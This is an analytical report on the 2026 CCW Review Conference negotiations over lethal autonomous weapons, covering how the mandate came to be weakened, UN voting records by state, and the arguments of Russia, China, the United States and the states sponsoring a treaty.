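Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, presided over the conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Governments arrived with very different ideas of what the next mandate should be:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiations on a binding treaty within one year.
- Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee dealing with autonomous weapons, proposed two years.
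- Britain, France and Germany preferred to leave the legal form of the outcome open.
- The United States proposed five years of work towards a nonbinding text.

Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that an Irish-led coalition of 50 states proposed a timetable for the one-year plan on 22 October. It included 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. France and Germany were in that coalition. Yet Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), also citing the Guardian, counts both among the countries that resisted a new law and advocated a nonbinding agreement. The two reports are hard to reconcile unless France and Germany wanted negotiations to begin but did not insist on a treaty at the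 end. France's position in September was close to this. It could accept a negotiating mandate but was ready to work on any mandate that everyone would support.

The US case for a longer process was partly practical, with its delegate arguing in September that an instrument would need more detailed legal and technical work than before, more sessions each year and subgroups on particular issues. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed the five-year proposal and said that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Both could be right about how long their preferred process would take, because the treaties Docherty worked on did not need the agreement of the main military powers.

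Russia wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions". Panama saw so little point in another round of discussions that it proposed limiting the group to at most five meeting days unless it got a negotiating mandate. Panama also raised Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots put the threshold at 65 parties and recommended this route if consensus failed. A single state could not then block the start of negotiations, but it could perhaps still block their conclusion. Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

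### A week of objections and a night of drafting

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Russia had used a similar method at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia refused to confirm the rules unless the others restricted observers' participation, so the parties met informally. On the final day of the 2026 conference, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair in a rare protest over the exclusion of several non-member countries.

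*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and Løvold relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. He writes that early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the plan's main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. One proposed alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the verbs used in the 2023 mandate.

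On Friday afternoon delegates saw a proposal for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. The pro-treaty states then made repeated concessions. They first accepted an instrument with binding and nonbinding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then gave up the presumption. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Thöni confirmed to AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

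Accounts differ on how much the United States was responsible for this. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for gradually weakening the text. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate filibustering but said that US delegates had been seeking consensus. The American preference for a long, nonbinding process is well documented, but the evidence of last-minute obstruction points mainly to Russia. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

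### What the new mandate requires

The parties agreed to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus, with 2028 as the target. They did not decide whether it would be binding or commit to including any prohibitions. Thöni told AFP that the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. This two-tier approach was what he expected of the talks, but Russia had just had the corresponding words removed from the mandate.

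Since 2023, the parties have moved from elements of an instrument to an instrument, but their position on legal force is roughly the same. They avoided returning to "consider and formulate", which may be why a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament and evidence that diplomacy can still work in a divided world. The Swiss foreign ministry, in a release reproduced by Ziegler, called it a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it, but according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), she said the glass might be "half full or half empty", given Guterres's hope for a binding deal in 2026.

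Campaigners mostly criticised the mandate. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found it disappointing because the technology was "racing ahead". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". In August, the ICRC had asked for a binding instrument that kept the prohibitions already in the draft and added a ban on targeting people, but the parties promised none of these.

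## Which states pushed for binding rules and which resisted

Russia and Belarus are the only states that voted against each of the first three Austrian-led resolutions. The United States voted for the second and against the third. India moved from voting against to abstaining, yet in Geneva it has remained one of the states most opposed to a treaty. A government's vote in New York is therefore not a reliable sign of what it will accept in the CCW.

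### How states voted in plenary

| State | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No | No | No |
| United States | Yes or absent | Yes | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Iran | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
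| Ukraine | Yes or absent | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Britain | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes or absent |
| France | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes or absent |
| Germany | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes or absent |
| Brazil | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes or absent |
| Pakistan | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes or absent |

The 2024 votes come from the UN General Assembly's roll call. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the source for 2023, and the press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025), the source for 2025, name only the states that voted no or abstained. Any other state either voted yes or did not vote, and 26 members did not vote in 2023 and 16 did not in 2025. Brazil sponsored the resolutions, so it almost certainly voted yes each time, and Britain, France and Germany probably did too.

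The latest vote, with 163 states in favour in October 2026, is not in the table because it took place in the First Committee. Committee and plenary totals differ with turnout. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that the 2024 plenary gained yes votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. The plenary had begun adopting disarmament texts by 4 December 2026, when CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported that a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology had passed.

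### Votes that changed

India voted against the 2023 resolution, along with Belarus, Mali and Russia, but abstained in 2024. The change in the text does not obviously explain why, because the 2024 resolution went further. It set up consultations in New York, which gave a government that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva more reason to object. Perhaps the promise that the consultations would complement the expert group's work was enough for India. It may also not have wanted to vote with Russia, Belarus and North Korea, the only states that voted no that year.

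India's view of a treaty does not seem to have changed. Human Rights Watch (2024) named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main powers using the consensus rule to block negotiations in the CCW. *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), published in the Austrian newspaper Heute just before the Review Conference, named the same four.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained in 2024, though none had opposed or abstained the year before. Ukraine was fighting Russia with drones, and the other five had reason to fear that they might have to do the same. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Countries that might need drones against a larger neighbour may well hesitate to support limits on them.

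But the war was still going on in December 2025, and by then only Poland abstained. The resolution had changed, though, and now concentrated on finishing the expert group's text and encouraged only "further exchanges" elsewhere. In committee that autumn, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states joined a British statement that supported this and insisted that any negotiations take place within the CCW. So the choice of forum probably mattered to them at least as much as the drones did. This is less certain for Ukraine, which did not join the statement.

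The United States voted yes in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to Human Rights Watch, that resolution contained no mandate for treaty negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed one. The US delegation voted no in 2025, under President Trump, but US opposition to a treaty was not new. The 2025 resolution also mentioned "future negotiations" in an operative paragraph, which a different administration might also have disliked.

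The votes on a separate resolution, about military AI in general, are better evidence of a change in policy. In that text the Assembly proposed three days of informal exchanges and no negotiations. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US delegation said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects this with Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. The delegation made this objection only to the military AI resolution, but it could easily apply to the autonomous weapons resolution, which the committee voted on the same day.

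The United States also voted against a resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, but that vote is less revealing because Britain and France opposed it too. In November 2026, US diplomats objected to a UN draft on the governance of non-military AI, which a committee approved by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The European Union also objected, yet its members Austria, Belgium and Ireland are among the keenest supporters of a weapons treaty, so wariness about the UN's role in civilian AI does not have to extend to weapons.

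Israel and Argentina also became less supportive in 2025. Israel went from abstaining to voting no, and Argentina from yes to abstaining.

### The objections and the replies

On 4 November 2025, two days before the committee voted, Russia explained its vote in detail. Britain spoke for 15 states, most of which supported the resolution, and Iran explained why it would abstain. The automatic transcript, *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (United Nations, 2025), includes all three statements.

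#### Existing law is enough

The Russian delegate argued that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and does not need updating for them. The sponsors agree that it applies but, like Guterres and the ICRC, say that governments interpret the general rules differently.

In the same speech, Russia objected to a paragraph applying human rights law to the weapons, arguing that such law covers only peacetime. The International Court of Justice took the opposite view in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, finding that human rights protections do not simply stop in war. If governments disagree about which body of law governs these weapons, existing law can hardly have settled how they may use them.

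#### The CCW is the proper forum

Russia called the CCW the "sole optimal setting" because it balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests and includes all the key states. The 15 states in the British group thought the expert group offered the best chance of rules that every state could accept. They also said negotiations must not prejudge the nature of the outcome, which allows for a nonbinding one.

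By 2025 the sponsors had largely conceded the point about where to negotiate. They still wanted a place in New York for states outside the CCW, and for subjects such as human rights and the spread of the weapons. Russia replied that outsiders could already take part in the expert group. That argument became less convincing in November 2026, when Russia held up the Review Conference in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes.

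#### A parallel track weakens the talks

Russia has made this complaint since the first resolution, which it said was meant to undermine what states had built in the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). In 2025 it added that the sponsors quoted only the parts of the expert group's mandate that suited them and treated negotiations as the group's final goal. This objection has some basis, because the mandate asked for elements of an instrument and did not mention negotiations, while the Assembly wanted the elements completed "with a view to" negotiations. Still, the Assembly left open whether those negotiations should produce a treaty.

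The sponsors mainly responded by promising that the New York consultations would complement the expert group's work. Russia saw no added value in the meeting and later complained that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions there (*First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, United Nations, 2025). If so, the meeting seems unlikely to have also endangered the Geneva talks. The expert group agreed its text in September 2026, after three Assembly resolutions, so the second track at least did not prevent agreement.

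#### Nobody has settled the definitions

Iran abstained partly because it found the scope of the resolution unclear. It had "serious concerns" about any move from lethal autonomous weapons to autonomous weapons in general. The distinction could matter for weapons such as a drone built to destroy unoccupied radar equipment.

The sponsors had left the definition to the expert group, which agreed on one ten months later. Governments can still argue about what it covers, but they can no longer say they have no starting point. Waiting for a complete definition before negotiating would also be odd, since negotiators usually bargain over a treaty's definitions.

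#### The weapons have military value

Governments seldom say openly that they want to keep a military advantage, but Russia came fairly close. It opposed "artificial bans" and argued that autonomous weapons could be more effective than ones with human operators and could reduce errors. It also complained that the sponsors wrote only about risks, and rejected "subjective" requirements such as ethical ones. Human Rights Watch notes that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye have all been investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons.

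The sponsors reply in the resolutions, where the Assembly warns of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. On this view, the advantage may not last long, because others will copy the weapons. Deen cites a New York Times report that drones have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front in Ukraine. The report covers drones of all kinds, not just autonomous ones, but the example should worry any large army that expects cheap autonomous weapons to give it an advantage.

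Russia's claim about errors may well be right for some systems. A drone might recognise trucks more reliably than a tired operator. That is a reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but the sponsors do not propose such a ban.

#### The same arguments about space weapons

At the same committee meeting, some of these governments took the opposite position on binding rules for weapons in outer space. Russia has promoted a binding treaty against placing weapons there. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected that the draft treaty did not define a space weapon and offered no way to verify compliance. New Zealand, one of Austria's regular co-sponsors on autonomous weapons, did not think a binding instrument on placing weapons in space would be viable.

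Russia clearly does not object to new arms control law in general. Its argument that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons probably depends a good deal on which weapons it wants to keep, although a state can have good reasons to want a treaty for one weapon and not for another.

### China's narrow ban

China has abstained each time, and its position differs from both Russia's and the sponsors'. In April 2018 it told the expert group that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. China's definition of these weapons means that such a ban would cover less than campaigners want.

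China listed five characteristics. The weapon must carry a lethal payload, operate without human intervention throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once launched, have indiscriminate effects, and learn from its surroundings in ways that go beyond what humans expected. In 2022 China used much the same list to describe "unacceptable" weapons, and treated weapons that remain under human control as acceptable.

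The truck-hunting drone would fall outside this ban if its operators could call it back. Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because an indiscriminate weapon that nobody can stop endangers the army that launches it. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. China could therefore support the ban and give up almost nothing it is likely to build.

China's position still differs from Russia's. China accepts that some autonomous weapons should be illegal and others permitted, which is the basic structure of the two-tier approach, and a negotiator could try to widen the illegal category. It has also been less hostile than Russia to discussing military AI at the UN. When Russia and the United States voted against the general resolution on military AI in December 2025, China neither opposed it nor abstained.

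### The states behind the push

Much of the early pressure came from Latin America and the Caribbean. In February 2023, five months before Guterres published his deadline, more than 30 states from the region endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. Fifteen Caribbean states adopted their own declaration in September, according to Human Rights Watch. That autumn, a group that Stop Killer Robots describes as cross-regional drafted the first resolution.

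Brazil, Mexico, Ireland, New Zealand and Belgium tabled each of the first three drafts with Austria, and before the Review Conference all five wanted a treaty negotiated within a year. They contributed in different ways besides:

- Brazil and Belgium had each provided a chair for the expert group.
- Ireland led the 50-state coalition that put a timetable to the one-year plan.
- Mexico has been wary of giving consensus any special authority. In the 2025 debate on space weapons, it put on record that it supported references to certain UN documents because of their content, and not because states had adopted them by consensus.
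- New Zealand's support carries some weight because, as its vote on space shows, it does not favour every proposed arms treaty.

By 2026 Panama was one of the most impatient states, though it had not been among the 21 that tabled the 2025 draft. It raised the possibility that a majority could call a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the CCW.

Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013, but its support may depend on where a treaty is negotiated. In 2025 it told the committee that, as a matter of principle, it does not support important arms control treaties concluded outside the UN. It was explaining its abstention on the cluster munitions treaty, which like-minded states had negotiated by themselves. If supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also negotiated outside the UN, they might lose Pakistan, while a treaty negotiated in the General Assembly would at least meet its stated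 condition.

### Why the counts of support differ

In the autumn of 2026, figures for the number of supportive states ranged from 76 to 163. They measure support for different things.

Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states voted for the fourth resolution in committee. This is the highest figure partly because a yes vote commits a government to so little. Computer Weekly pointed out after the first resolution that such texts are not binding. A government that voted yes in 2025 endorsed completing the expert group's text with a view to future negotiations, but it did not promise to support a treaty, join one or stop buying the weapons. Campaigners can still quote the vote back to a government that later tries to prevent talks.

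The United States voted for the 2024 resolution just after helping to keep a negotiating mandate out of the text, the clearest example of a state supporting a resolution without committing to binding rules. Many members of the British group, such as Japan and Sweden, could also support the resolutions while leaving the legal form of the outcome open.

The campaign counts about 130 states that favour a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 in January 2024. Being on such a list is stronger evidence of a government's preference than a vote for the resolution, but it does not show which weapons the government would ban or whether it would accept a treaty without the military powers. Many of these states are also outside the CCW and have no say in its decisions.

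This figure is easily confused with one from September 2026, when AFP reported that "nearly 130" countries had agreed on the expert group's text. The group adopted the text by consensus, so that number is roughly the whole membership of the CCW, including opponents of a treaty such as Russia, the United States and Türkiye.

At the Review Conference, 98 states supported a binding protocol or were open to one. Those that were open to one would go along with a treaty but would also settle for less. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up about three quarters of its membership, well above the 65 that campaigners say Article 8 requires. The less committed among them might not vote to override Russia, however. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a summary of a Guardian report, puts the number that wanted binding law at more than 100.

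The lowest figure, 76, is the number of states that accepted the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 in September 2025. Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions, reported in 2026 that more than 70 states supported the group's work on the elements. These states are not necessarily all among the 98. A government may want a treaty but consider the text too weak to start from, or may be willing to negotiate on the text only if the result is not binding.
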